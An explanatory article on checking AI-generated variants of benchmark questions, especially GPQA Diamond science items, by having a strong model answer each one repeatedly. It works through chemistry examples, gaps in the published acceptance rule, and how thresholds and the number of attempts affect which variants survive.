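# Filtering AI-generated benchmark questions by repeated model answers when no program can check them

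## Why benchmarks need new questions and why their answer keys are hard to check

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare AI systems. For language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, most questions are short texts. Each question has an answer key, which is the answer its author recorded as correct. A model's score is the share of questions on which its answer matches the key, so a model that answers correctly loses the point if the key is wrong.

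Cheng, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance and Princeton University (2026) estimate in *VeRA* that writing a single competition problem typically takes a professional mathematician days. A faster method is to have a language model rewrite an existing question, called the seed, into new questions, called variants. A variant may reword the seed, change the options of a multiple-choice question, or substitute part of the content, such as a number or a chemical compound. If the rewriting works as intended, the developer knows what the variant's answer should be, but someone has to check that it worked. Cheng and colleagues check with a program where they can. Otherwise, they use repeated arbitration, in which a strong model answers the variant several times and they keep the variant if most of the answers match the expected one.

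### Leakage and saturation

A model can answer public benchmark questions correctly without reasoning. Its developer may have deliberately trained it on them, its training data may include web pages containing the questions and their solutions, or it may find the answers online if it has internet access. A high score alone therefore can't establish that the model reasoned its way to the answers.

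Variants can expose leakage, because a remembered answer does not fit a changed question. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the thirty 2024 problems and the thirty 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and tested sixteen models on the originals and the variants. Average accuracy fell from 84.5% to 70.2% on the 2024 problems, and from 79.2% to 72.1% on the 2025 problems. The drop was twice as large on the older problems, which had circulated for longer. One model, GPT-5.1-high, dropped 16.7 points on the 2024 problems and 0.3 points on the 2025 problems.

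Familiarity with the older problems is the natural explanation, but thirty problems a year is a small sample, and some variants took more work than their seeds. One seed is about colourings of a regular octagon. Its variant uses a twelve-sided polygon, where the solver must go through cases with up to six coloured corners instead of four, so a model could fail the variant without having memorised the seed.

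The other reason for making variants is saturation. Once every strong model scores 95% or more, the questions they still miss are too few to determine which model is better, and some of those questions may have wrong answer keys. Variants can help if the rewriting makes the questions harder, which rewording alone may not do.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently of their developers, rebuilt its composite index in October so that 60% of it comes from tests with private questions or withheld answers. It also removed saturated and public questions from one of its own tests and revised ambiguous or erroneous ones. Secrecy protects against leakage, but it also keeps outsiders from inspecting the answer keys. A developer who can produce sound variants of questions on demand has less need for secrecy.

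### Keys that a program can compute

Sometimes code can supply the key. Suppose that in a seed question, Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob, and the solver must say how many she has left. A developer can replace the numbers with variables, so that Alice has *n* apples and gives away *k*, then write a few lines of code that pick whole numbers with *k* no larger than *n* and return *n* − *k*. With *n* = 12 and *k* = 7, the key is 5. The same code can label as many variants as anyone wants without a person or model having to answer them. With this method, called program verification, the developer checks the code once for all the variants instead of checking each key.

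The method reaches well past arithmetic. One AIME problem from 2024 gives a triangle *ABC* whose outer circle, through the corners, has radius *R* = 13 and whose inner circle, touching the sides, has radius *r* = 6. The line from corner *A* to the inner circle's centre *I* is perpendicular to the line from *I* to the outer circle's centre *O*, and the solver must find the product *AB* · *AC*. The program that Cheng and colleagues show for this problem works in three steps:

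- Euler's formula gives *OI*² = *R*(*R* − 2*r*).
- The right angle at *I* gives *IA*² = *R*² − *OI*², which simplifies to 2*Rr*.
- A standard identity gives *AB* · *AC* = *IA*² + 4*Rr*, so the answer is always 6*Rr*.

For the seed, this gives 468, which matches the published key. For a variant with *R* = 14 and *r* = 5, it gives 420.

Some questions have no numbers that a template could vary. In one invented but ordinary chemistry example, a molecule contains two reactive groups, a ketone and an ester, and the solver must choose the reagent that reduces the ketone and leaves the ester unchanged. The options are sodium borohydride, lithium aluminium hydride, potassium permanganate and sodium hydroxide, and the keyed answer is sodium borohydride.

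A language model can rewrite this question so that it reads well but has a faulty answer key. If the model swaps the ketone for a carboxylic acid, the old key is wrong, because sodium borohydride on its own does not reduce carboxylic acids. If it keeps the molecule but replaces potassium permanganate with aluminium isopropoxide in isopropanol, meant as a more tempting distractor (a wrong option), two options are right, because that mixture also reduces ketones and spares esters.

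If a programmer stored facts like these in a table for code to look up, the table would be the answer key, and a chemist would have to check it. The same problem arises in biology, where which of four experiments would distinguish two explanations depends on facts about the organism that no formula can supply. Many graduate science questions, especially in physics, do reduce to calculation, and a program can check those. Cheng and colleagues claim only that a deterministic program check is not always possible for graduate science questions, and they give the domain knowledge involved as the reason.

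### How GPQA Diamond's makers checked its keys

They met this problem on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is the most selective part of GPQA, which David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues published in 2023. GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", where "Google-proof" means that a clever person outside the field should not be able to find the answers with a search engine. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

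Specialists wrote the questions. Two experts in the same field then attempted each one, and the writer could revise it after the first attempt. Three skilled non-experts, trained in other fields, also attempted each question, with unrestricted use of the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the non-experts spent over half an hour per question on average and got 34% right.

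The experts' answers matched the key on 65% of all the questions collected. One of GPQA's makers discusses the other 35% in a blog post, *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?*. In about a quarter of these disagreements, the expert later described a mistake of their own, and counting those as agreements raises the rate to 74%. The remaining 26% is an upper estimate of the share of flawed questions, because experts also make mistakes they don't notice.

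According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard page from another independent tester, a question entered the Diamond subset if the experts answered it correctly and at most one of the three non-experts did. The blog post adds that a question could also qualify if one expert was right and the other had made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Because Diamond questions were chosen partly because experts got them right, the 65% figure cannot describe experts' performance on Diamond, although leaderboards sometimes list it for that subset.

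This was already a filter based on independent answers. The experts' answers tested whether a question had one defensible answer, and the non-experts' answers tested whether it was hard. Repeated arbitration keeps the first test but replaces the two specialists, who had different training and different gaps in knowledge, with one model asked several times.

Even the human version let errors through. The blog post discusses a question on quantum computation that misused a technical term and contained a wrong coefficient, though a physicist who wrote in after publication could still tell that the keyed answer was correct. Experts can also pick the keyed option for a bad reason. The post's author therefore puts the share of sound questions in Diamond between 74% and 100%, and guesses, without a measurement, that it is near the top of that range.

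Repeating the exercise for variants would be expensive. GPQA cost about $120,000 to make, excluding its lead developer's salary, and experts earned almost $100 an hour. Cheng and colleagues ended up with 871 variants of the Diamond questions. If one expert check takes fifteen minutes, which the post suggests is plausible, two checks per variant would take about 435 hours and cost about $43,000, not counting question repairs or pay for non-experts.

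Statistics can narrow the search for wrong answer keys. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, consider it infeasible to find errors by hand among thousands of questions, so they use response patterns to pick out suspicious ones for experts to review. Experts are still needed because non-experts cannot reliably settle disputes about some keys, such as those in GPQA. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applies a related method to 19,164 benchmark questions, 165 of them from GPQA Diamond, and for this reason its reference labels assume that every GPQA key is correct.

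Six GPQA questions nevertheless crossed the audit's threshold for suspicion. Typically, weak models answered them almost at random, while stronger models chose the same plausible distractor. This pattern could mean either that the key is wrong and the stronger models are right, or that the distractor misled them. Someone who knows the field has to decide which.

### Scores near the ceiling

When GPQA appeared, GPT-4 scored 39% on its 198-question Diamond set. By October 2026, the best result on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page was 96.3%, or about seven misses, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's list of 1 September with 95.45%, or nine misses.

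Below first place, seventeen models on the Vals AI list score between 92.4% and 95.5%, a spread of six questions. If we treat the 198 questions as a random sample of all possible questions of this kind, a score of 95% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, or three questions, so much of the ranking at the top could be luck. The true ceiling is probably a little below 100%, since a few of the remaining misses may be due to faulty questions.

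Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), an essay from a research institute that tracks AI progress, described GPQA as "clearly saturated" in May. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page lists it among legacy evaluations. Saturation has one advantage for anyone making variants, though. The strongest models now answer nearly all the seed questions correctly, so it is at least plausible to use one of them as a checker.

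### Why one model gives different answers

Asking the same model a question twice can be useful because its answer may change. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Most draws don't affect the final answer, but occasionally one leads the model to a different assumption, such as which reagent is in excess, and the model then chooses a different option.

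A model has some probability of giving each possible answer to a question, and each attempt samples one answer. Suppose it chooses B with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.2. Three separate attempts will all return B only about half the time, since 0.8³ is about 0.51. The attempts have to be separate because a model that can see its earlier answer may just repeat it.

The variation is large enough to matter in practice. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of reasoning about scientific images, ran each of its 161 tasks three times. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, got all three runs right on 103 tasks, or 64%. Many models solved a similar number of tasks at least once, and the top scorers stood out for solving them more consistently. These tasks involve images, code and many steps, so they leave more room for variation than a four-option question does.

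Testers therefore often ask each question several times and average the results. Cheng and colleagues score every model on five attempts per question. Taking the most common answer instead of the average can change the score. Epoch AI, comparing developers' published GPQA Diamond scores with its own, noted that a developer could inflate a result by majority vote over many samples, though it found no evidence that any had. More attempts make the vote more likely to select the model's most probable answer, so voting helps when that answer is correct and makes the error more consistent when it is wrong.

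## The procedure, step by step

Cheng and colleagues described repeated arbitration in an appendix to the first version of their paper, in February 2026. They used it only on GPQA Diamond, their one benchmark outside mathematics. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model writes a variant by paraphrasing the seed question, modifying its distractors or making a controlled substitution in its content.
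2. The evaluator, a strong model whose only job is to answer variants, solves the variant *K* times independently.
3. If a majority of the attempts return the expected answer, the developer accepts the variant.
4. If the answers are inconsistent, the developer rejects it.

The evaluator only answers the variant and does not judge whether it is a good question. The developer infers from the answers whether the rewriting worked.

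### One question changed in three ways

An invented undergraduate chemistry question shows what can go wrong with each kind of change. It is much easier than any question in GPQA, but changing it causes the same problems.

4-octyne is a chain of eight carbon atoms with a triple bond in the middle, which makes it an internal alkyne. Adding two hydrogen atoms turns the triple bond into a double bond, and the molecule becomes 4-octene, an alkene. The two halves of the chain can then lie on opposite sides of the double bond (the *trans* form) or on the same side (the *cis* form). The seed question asks which reagent turns 4-octyne into *trans*-4-octene, and it has four options:

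- Sodium in liquid ammonia, which is the answer key.
- Hydrogen with Lindlar's catalyst, a deliberately weakened palladium catalyst, which gives the *cis* form.
- Hydrogen with ordinary palladium on carbon, which keeps adding hydrogen until no double bond is left.
- Ozone, which cuts the chain at the triple bond.

**Paraphrase.** A good paraphrase might say that a chemist has 4-octyne, wants the *trans* form of 4-octene, and must choose a reagent. The answer key stays the same. A careless paraphrase might ask how to make 4-octene from 4-octyne. Without the word "trans", both sodium in ammonia and Lindlar's catalyst are correct, but a proofreader who knew no chemistry wouldn't notice the problem.

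**Distractor modification.** Suppose the model replaces the distractor ozone with sodium borohydride. Sodium borohydride contains the same metal as the key, sodium in liquid ammonia, but does not react with an ordinary alkyne. The key is still the only correct answer, and the question may be a little harder. If the model instead chooses lithium in liquid ammonia, the question has two correct options, because lithium, like sodium, gives electrons to the alkyne while the ammonia supplies the hydrogen. A tempting distractor has to resemble the right answer, but a closer resemblance increases the risk that the distractor is also correct.

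**Controlled substitution.** The model could replace 4-octyne with 3-hexyne, a shorter internal alkyne, and ask for *trans*-3-hexene without changing the answer key. If it changes "trans" to "cis", the correct answer becomes hydrogen with Lindlar's catalyst, so the variant needs a new key.

In an automatic pipeline, a model will have to supply that new key, which makes substitution different from the other two changes. If a paraphrase or a new distractor leaves the answer unchanged, the expected answer is still the one that GPQA's experts wrote and checked, and the evaluator only has to show that the rewriting did not affect it. After a change from "trans" to "cis", no expert has written or checked the expected answer. The filter then compares answers from two models, or from a single model if the same one writes the key and answers the question.

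### What the rule leaves open

Suppose *K* is 5 and the evaluator receives the variant with lithium as an option. Two options are correct, but the evaluator can give only one answer per attempt. It answers sodium in three attempts and lithium in two.

Most of the attempts returned the expected answer, so the variant should be accepted under step 3. But the answers are also inconsistent, at least in the ordinary sense of the word, so it should be rejected under step 4. The published protocol does not specify which step takes precedence. It also has a second gap. If the model changes "trans" to "cis" but does not change the key, all five attempts may return Lindlar's catalyst. Neither step then applies, because the answers are consistent with one another but most do not match the expected answer.

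| Five answers from the evaluator | Majority for the expected answer? | All answers the same? | Outcome under the published rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 expected | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| 3 expected, 2 for one other option | Yes | No | Both steps apply |
| 2 expected, 2 for a second option, 1 for a third | No | No | Reject |
| 5 for the same unexpected option | No | Yes | Neither step applies |

The most natural fix is to read "inconsistent" as "without a majority for the expected answer". The developer would then correctly reject the variant with the forgotten key but wrongly accept the one with lithium, because the only sign of its flaw was the two lithium answers, which were in the minority. Requiring five matching answers would catch this flaw, but the developer would also lose sound variants whenever the evaluator made a single mistake.

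### How many variants passed

Cheng and colleagues kept 871 variants, or 4.4 per seed. About 85% of the paraphrases and 70% of the distractor modifications passed the filter. If controlled substitutions passed at a rate between those two, the model must have written roughly 1,025 to 1,245 variants, and the filter discarded roughly 150 to 375 of them.

A sound variant can fail this check because the evaluator answers it wrongly, so these rates are not the share of variants that were sound. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, which Cheng and colleagues used by default to write and judge their mathematics variants, averaged 81.9% on the original GPQA Diamond questions in their tests. The best of the sixteen models they tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, averaged 86.7%. An evaluator of about that strength would get 13% to 18% of the original questions wrong. The 15% loss of paraphrases is therefore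 about what one would expect even if every paraphrase were perfect.

The further drop to 70% for distractor modifications is harder to explain, since these variants came from the same seeds. Some of them probably acquired a second correct option, as in the lithium example. Others may have acquired a better wrong option that misled the evaluator, in which case the filter rejected the kind of question that a developer with a saturated benchmark wants. The acceptance rates don't distinguish these causes, so someone would have to read a sample of the rejected variants.

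### What is missing from the published account

Cheng and colleagues do not give *K*, name the evaluator or describe how they sampled its answers, so anyone repeating the procedure would have to guess its main settings. They also report no human check of the 871 variants.

The number 5 appears often in the paper, but never as the value of *K*. It is the number of answers per question used to score the tested models, of variants sought from each mathematics seed, of sets of values drawn for each proposed template, and of judgments in a check on harder mathematics problems. Which model served as the evaluator matters at least as much as *K*. If it was also one of the sixteen tested models, the filter will have kept questions that this model tends to get right.

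The sampling settings determine how informative the repeated attempts are. The most important setting is usually temperature, which controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. Near zero it rarely does, so five attempts are nearly identical. At a high temperature the attempts differ more, but some of the differences are random errors that are uninformative about the question. Agreement among all five attempts therefore means little unless the temperature is also reported.

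Six auditors with doctorates in science or engineering checked 220 of the mathematics variants, whose answers came from code. They solved the problems without seeing the code and accepted all 220 variants. These were 60 variants from each of two years of AIME and 100 from Beyond-AIME, a harder set of competition-style problems. For the science variants, which had no such code, Cheng and colleagues report no human check, only the evaluator's answers.

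When the software for mathematics cannot produce an acceptable variant that keeps the seed's method of solution, it restates the seed instead, as it did for 11 of the 100 Beyond-AIME questions. Cheng and colleagues do not say whether the 871 science variants include any restatements. If they do, those items would offer little protection against a model that had memorised the original.

Later versions of the paper describe the procedure in less detail. In the September 2026 version, Cheng and colleagues still call it arbitration and keep its results separate from the mathematical ones because no program checks the labels. By November they say only that language models validate the answers. They add that they do not use the GPQA variants to test whether models are familiar with the originals.

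The abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, does not fill these gaps either. In it, Cheng and colleagues list GPQA Diamond as one of their test sets but do not mention arbitration, and the human-audited releases they list, the 220 variants and 2,187 harder ones, are all mathematical. Their code is public, but the commands in the first version of the paper cover only the data formats for three mathematics sets, AIME, Beyond-AIME and AMO-Bench, and not GPQA.

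### Details that decide whether the check works

A developer who adopts the four steps still has to decide what the evaluator sees and how to compare its answers. Any of these choices, even one that seems minor, can make the filter accept variants for reasons unrelated to their quality.

Each attempt needs a fresh context that contains only the question and its instructions, without the evaluator's earlier answers. If the same model wrote the variant, the context must also exclude the conversation in which it did so. That conversation contains the intended answer and perhaps a justification for it, so an evaluator that continued from there would be agreeing with a given answer instead of working one out independently.

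For the same reason, the developer has to hide the expected answer, the seed question and the seed's key from the evaluator. A paraphrase has the same expected answer as its seed, so an evaluator that could see the seed and its key could copy the key instead of solving the paraphrase. For the variant that had lost the word "trans", it could return sodium in liquid ammonia five times without checking whether Lindlar's catalyst would also work.

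The order of the options can create false agreement too. A configuration file on Hugging Face's *GPQA* page, written for a common testing tool, lists three incorrect answers and then the correct one, so the answer is always D until a separate setting shuffles the options. If a developer reused that layout and forgot to shuffle, every correct answer would come last. An evaluator that tends to pick the last option on questions it can't solve would then match the correct answers.

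Shuffling once per variant removes that pattern, but an evaluator that favors one position can still appear to know the answer. Suppose an evaluator cannot solve a four-option question and always picks the last option. If the order stays fixed over five attempts, there is one chance in four that the key is last, and in that case all five attempts match it. If the developer reshuffles before every attempt, the evaluator's answers will usually disagree with each other, and each has its own one-in-four chance of matching the key. Three or more of the five will then match only about one time in ten, and all five about one time in a thousand.

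When the order of the options changes between attempts, the developer must compare the text of the chosen options rather than their letters. Sodium in liquid ammonia may be B in one attempt and D in the next. Software that compared letters would record a disagreement where there was none, or count a vote for lithium as a vote for sodium because both were B. If the evaluator writes its answer in words, the software must also treat "Na in NH₃" and "sodium in liquid ammonia" as the same answer.

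Some replies don't choose a single option. If sodium and lithium are both correct, a careful evaluator might reply that either would work. This reply is especially useful because it identifies the flaw in the question, but software that looks only for a single letter will either discard it as unreadable or take the first letter it finds. A developer would do better to count such replies separately and read them, or to let the evaluator report that no option is correct or that several are.

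### Solving the question or judging the answer

A developer could save effort by showing a model the variant with its expected answer and asking whether the answer is correct. Meta Probing Agents, a 2024 system for rewriting benchmark questions, used a similar check. One model rewrote a question, and another compared it with the original and answered yes or no on whether the meaning was the same.

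The lithium variant shows the weakness of asking a judge only whether the given answer is correct. Sodium in liquid ammonia is a correct answer, so an accurate judge would approve the flawed question. The developer would have to ask about every other option as well. If the evaluator solves the question instead, lithium can appear among its answers even if no one suspected that option. A comparison of meanings could also miss this flaw, because the wording of the question has not changed.

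Judges can also be poor at the narrower task of classifying a proposed answer as right or wrong. In a side study, Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, at its low reasoning setting, on 195 proposed answers to 58 hard competition problems. Averaged over three runs, it accepted about 25 of the 137 wrong answers and rejected about 28 of the 58 right ones. When five copies of the model debated each answer in different roles, one of which was to solve the problem afresh, the number of wrong answers accepted fell to 3 per run and the number of right answers rejected fell to 21.

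This result is a reason not to rely on a single yes-or-no judgment, but it supports repeated solving only indirectly. The debate used up to 25 calls per answer, while the single judge used one, and the debate combined solving with several other checks. Cheng and colleagues did not test plain repeated solving on the same problems.

A judge does check the harder mathematics variants, but it must pass a test on each new question. It sees the question five times, twice with the answer that the program computed and three times with a slightly altered one, and must classify at least four of the five correctly. A judge that accepts every answer gets only two right and fails. This test suits numerical answers because they are easy to alter. For a question with four options, the obvious wrong answers to use are the distractors, and asking about each in turn is close to having the model solve the question.

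Solving a question can be harder than judging a worked solution, because the evaluator has to reach the answer on its own, and a model may be able to follow an argument that it would not have found. On a question at the edge of its ability, a good judge shown a worked solution might approve a sound variant that an evaluator working alone would get wrong.

### Answer-Consistency and AutoSciBench

Repeated arbitration closely resembles Answer-Consistency, an earlier filter that *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) applies to training data. First, a model studies example questions, reasons its way to a new one and writes a target answer. A model then answers the new question *K* times without seeing the notes used to create the question. If the majority answer differs from the target, the filter discards the question.

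Their rule has neither of the gaps in the table above. A question passes if the target wins 3 to 2, and fails if all five votes go to another answer. The rule may be more lenient than that of Cheng and colleagues. If "majority vote" means the most common answer, as it often does, a question passes with two votes out of five for the target when the other three attempts all differ from one another. It would fail under Cheng and colleagues' rule, because two out of five is not a majority.

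Yu and colleagues compare this with an older filter called Self-Consistency, which has no target. It takes the most common answer as the key and discards the question if that answer receives less than half of the votes. Answer-Consistency discards the *cis* variant whose key was not updated, because the votes for Lindlar's catalyst don't match the target. Self-Consistency keeps the question and gives it the correct key. But it would also accept a wrong answer that received at least half of the votes, because it has no target to compare them with.

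The argument for having a target answer is that it draws on different information from the later attempts. The model that wrote the question had access to how the problem was put together, while the later attempts start from the finished text. Agreement between them therefore comes from partly separate evidence. The argument is stronger for GPQA paraphrases, because their expected answers come from human experts rather than a model's notes.

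Yu and colleagues report that Answer-Consistency works better than Self-Consistency, judging the filters by how well a model performs after training on the surviving questions. That measure suits their purpose, but it does not establish how many of the surviving answers are correct, which matters much more directly for a benchmark. They also accept that a discarded question may have been too difficult rather than mislabelled. Someone assembling training data can usually generate a replacement, whereas someone renewing a saturated benchmark is short of difficult questions in particular.

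In *AutoSciBench*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use repeated attempts almost in reverse, to measure how difficult a task is. They generate tasks for AI agents, which are models that can run code and inspect files. In one example, the agent receives a table of ionic radii and a file of classification rules, and must work out which crystal structure the compound CsPbBr₃ will form. For each task they run *K* independent trials and record the final answers and the steps that led to them. They measure difficulty by the share of trials that succeed, which assumes that the agents cannot see the answer.

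In repeated arbitration, a variant that the evaluator nearly always answers as expected counts as a success, whereas Kim and colleagues consider a task that agents nearly always solve too easy and send it back for revision. They want tasks that agents often fail, so they cannot treat failure as a sign that a task is broken. A separate judge model therefore reads the agents' work and rates whether the question and data support a single well-defined answer and how reliably the agents reach it. A task is finished only when it is both verifiable and hard.

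In the 3 to 2 split, reading more than the final answers could show whether the question is at fault. An attempt that chose lithium may include a remark that sodium would do equally well, and a judge could use that remark to identify the question as faulty. The remark might be absent, or the judge, which is also a language model, might miss it. But a developer who keeps only the final answers discards the best evidence of why they differ.

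## How many attempts, and how much agreement

To use repeated arbitration, a developer has to choose how many attempts to make at each variant (*K*) and how many of those attempts must match the expected answer (the acceptance threshold). A higher threshold discards many sound variants, and with some kinds of flaw it also increases the share of flawed variants among those that survive.

### The chance that a variant passes

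Let *p* be the chance that one attempt at a variant returns the expected answer. An easy, sound variant might have *p* = 0.95. The chemistry question that lists both sodium and lithium might have *p* = 0.6, because the evaluator picks lithium the rest of the time. A sound question that the evaluator finds hard might also have *p* = 0.6, so it would pass as often as the flawed one.

Suppose the developer makes five attempts and requires at least three matches. Each attempt starts in a fresh context, so the result of one does not affect the next. The chance of three matches followed by two misses is therefore *p*³(1 − *p*)². Three matches can occur in ten different orders, so the chance of exactly three is 10*p*³(1 − *p*)². Adding the chances of exactly four and exactly five gives the chance of acceptance:

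10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

At *p* = 0.8 the three terms are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, which add up to 0.94. For any *K* and threshold *m*, the developer sums C(*K*, *j*) *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ᴷ⁻ʲ for every *j* from *m* to *K*, where C(*K*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* attempts match. Statisticians call this sum a binomial tail.

| Chance that one attempt matches (*p*) | At least 3 of 5 | At least 4 of 5 | All 5 |
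|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.59 |

A variant has an even chance of passing at *p* = 0.50 if the developer requires three matches out of five, at about 0.69 for four, and at about 0.87 for all five. Requiring all five can therefore reject many sound questions. Even if the evaluator answers a question correctly nine times out of ten, the question fails the filter about 41% of the time.

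Five matches out of five on one variant also do not establish that the evaluator nearly always gives that answer. A variant with *p* = 0.55 gets five matches out of five about 5% of the time.

### More attempts sharpen the cut at one half

Under a majority rule, raising *K* makes variants with *p* above one half pass more often and variants with *p* below one half pass less often.

| Attempts (majority required) | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.8 |
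|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| 21 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.83 | over 0.99 |
| 101 | under 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |

Adding attempts never moves a variant's chance of acceptance from one side of one half to the other. If the developer goes from three attempts to five, the two extra attempts can change the outcome only when the first three split 2 to 1. They turn an acceptance into a rejection if both miss, and a rejection into an acceptance if both match. If *p* is the chance that an attempt matches, the chance of acceptance changes by 3*p*²(1 − *p*)²(2*p* − 1), which is positive when *p* is above one half, zero at one half and negative below it. The same argument applies to each further pair of attempts.

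The French mathematician Condorcet published this result for juries in 1785. If each juror independently is more likely than not to reach the right verdict, the majority of a larger jury is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror's chance is below one half, a larger jury is more likely to be wrong.

Condorcet's theorem is about whether voters are right, but an attempt in repeated arbitration only has to match the expected answer, which may be wrong. A large *K* can therefore make a developer confident that *p* is above one half, but not that the expected answer is correct.

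Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced this kind of voting to language-model reasoning in 2022 with a technique called self-consistency. They had a model work through the same question many times and took its most common final answer. The Self-Consistency filter that Yu and colleagues used for comparison is named after this technique.

The most common answer may have less than half the votes, and it may be wrong. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that reaches the correct answer 45% of the time and one particular wrong answer 46% of the time. As the number of samples grows, the chance that the vote selects the correct answer approaches zero.

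A filter's threshold depends on whether the expected answer must get more than half the votes or only be the most common. Suppose the model gives the expected answer with probability *p* = 0.45 and the other three options split the rest equally. With many attempts, the variant will almost certainly be rejected under the "more than half" rule and accepted under the "most common" rule. On a four-option question, the threshold under the looser rule can be as low as one quarter.

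An even *K* also raises the agreement threshold, which an odd *K* avoids. More than half of four attempts means three, so the developer is in effect requiring 75% agreement. At *p* = 0.8, a variant passes 90% of the time with three attempts but only 82% of the time with four.

The number of attempts needed depends mostly on how close *p* is to one half. A standard bound, which Chen and colleagues use for repeated comparisons between two solutions, limits the chance of a wrong majority to at most e^(−2*K*(*p* − ½)²). Halving the distance between *p* and one half therefore requires about four times as many attempts. Five attempts are enough to accept a variant with *p* = 0.85 at least 95% of the time, but *p* = 0.6 requires roughly 65 and *p* = 0.55 roughly 270.

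Requiring all *K* attempts to agree is a stricter standard when *K* is larger, because each extra attempt makes every variant less likely to pass, including the good ones. At *p* = 0.9, the chance of passing is 59% with five attempts, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty.

### A batch with two kinds of flaw

A developer cares less about any single variant than about how many of the survivors are flawed. That depends on the mixture of variants going in. Suppose, with assumed numbers, that a language model writes 1,000 variants:

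- 900 are sound, and the evaluator returns the expected answer with *p* = 0.85.
- 50 are flawed in a way that scatters the answers, with *p* = 0.3.
- 50 have a wrong key that the evaluator steadily returns, with *p* = 0.9, because it makes the same mistake that produced the key.

| | Before filtering | At least 3 of 5 | At least 4 of 5 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 900 | 876 | 752 | 399 |
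| Flawed, answers scatter | 50 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Flawed, steady wrong answer | 50 | 50 | 46 | 30 |
| Total kept (before rounding) | 1,000 | 934 | 799 | 429 |
| Flawed share of those kept | 10% | 6.2% | 5.9% | 6.9% |

The majority rule keeps 93% of the candidates, and 6.2% of those kept are flawed. Unanimity keeps only 43%, and 6.9% of those kept are flawed, so it discards more than half of the sound candidates and produces a slightly worse benchmark.

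The majority rule has already removed most of the variants whose answers scatter, so requiring unanimity removes few more of them. Most of the remaining variants are either sound (*p* = 0.85) or steady errors, whose keys are wrong (*p* = 0.9). Because *p* is higher for the steady errors, moving from majority to unanimity removes only 40% of those that survived, compared with 54% of the surviving sound variants.

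Under unanimity, adding attempts would make this worse. With twenty attempts, only about 4% of the candidates would survive, and 15% of those would be flawed. A majority rule with a very large *K* would do better but could not get the flawed share below 5.3%, because it would keep all the sound variants and all 50 steady errors.

The stricter rule, unanimity, does better when the flaws make the evaluator's answers vary. If the 900 sound variants stay the same but all 100 flawed ones resemble the lithium question and have *p* = 0.5, a majority rule keeps 93% of the candidates, and 5.4% of those are flawed. Unanimity keeps 40%, but only 0.8% of those are flawed.

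The result also depends on the assumption that every sound variant has *p* = 0.85. An evaluator that solved the same 85% of the sound variants every time and never solved the rest would have the same average accuracy. Unanimity would then keep the same sound variants as any lower threshold. With the original 100 flawed variants, the flawed share would be 7.0% under the majority rule and 3.7% under unanimity, which reverses the ranking in the table.

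Real evaluators probably fall somewhere between these extremes, with many easy questions near *p* = 1 and a smaller group in the middle. A published accuracy score doesn't show this distribution. To choose a threshold, a developer could have experts label a sample of variants as sound or flawed, then run the evaluator perhaps twenty times on each variant and compare the two groups' match rates.

### Thresholds that researchers have measured

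Cheng and colleagues do not report how different thresholds would have changed their GPQA variants, so the evidence must come from related filters. In *WildSci* (Liu, Nathani and colleagues, 2026), models solve new science questions, much as they do in repeated arbitration. In the other filters with useful figures, models judge something they are given.

One of these is noise discrimination, Cheng and colleagues' test of whether a judge can tell a program's answer from slightly altered ones. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) uses judges to check rewritten problems from the Putnam, a North American university mathematics competition, together with their proofs. *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step* (Shen, Wong and colleagues, 2025) presents MathQ-Verify, which checks only whether a question is well formed.

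| Filter | What each vote does | Who votes | Rule for acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated arbitration | Solves the question | One model, *K* times | Majority match the expected answer |
| WildSci | Solves the question | Two models, four times each | Sorted into full and majority agreement |
| Noise discrimination | Judges a given answer | One model, five times | Four of five verdicts correct |
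| Putnam variants | Judges a given question and proof | One model, five times per round | Two unanimous rounds in a row |
| MathQ-Verify | Judges the question, with no answer | Several different models | Varies, including two of two |

WildSci uses a language model to write each question and its answer from a research paper, and the finished questions have ten options. Two models then each answer every question four times at a temperature of 0.8, and may reply that it is unanswerable. Liu and colleagues sort the questions by how many of the eight replies match the original answer.

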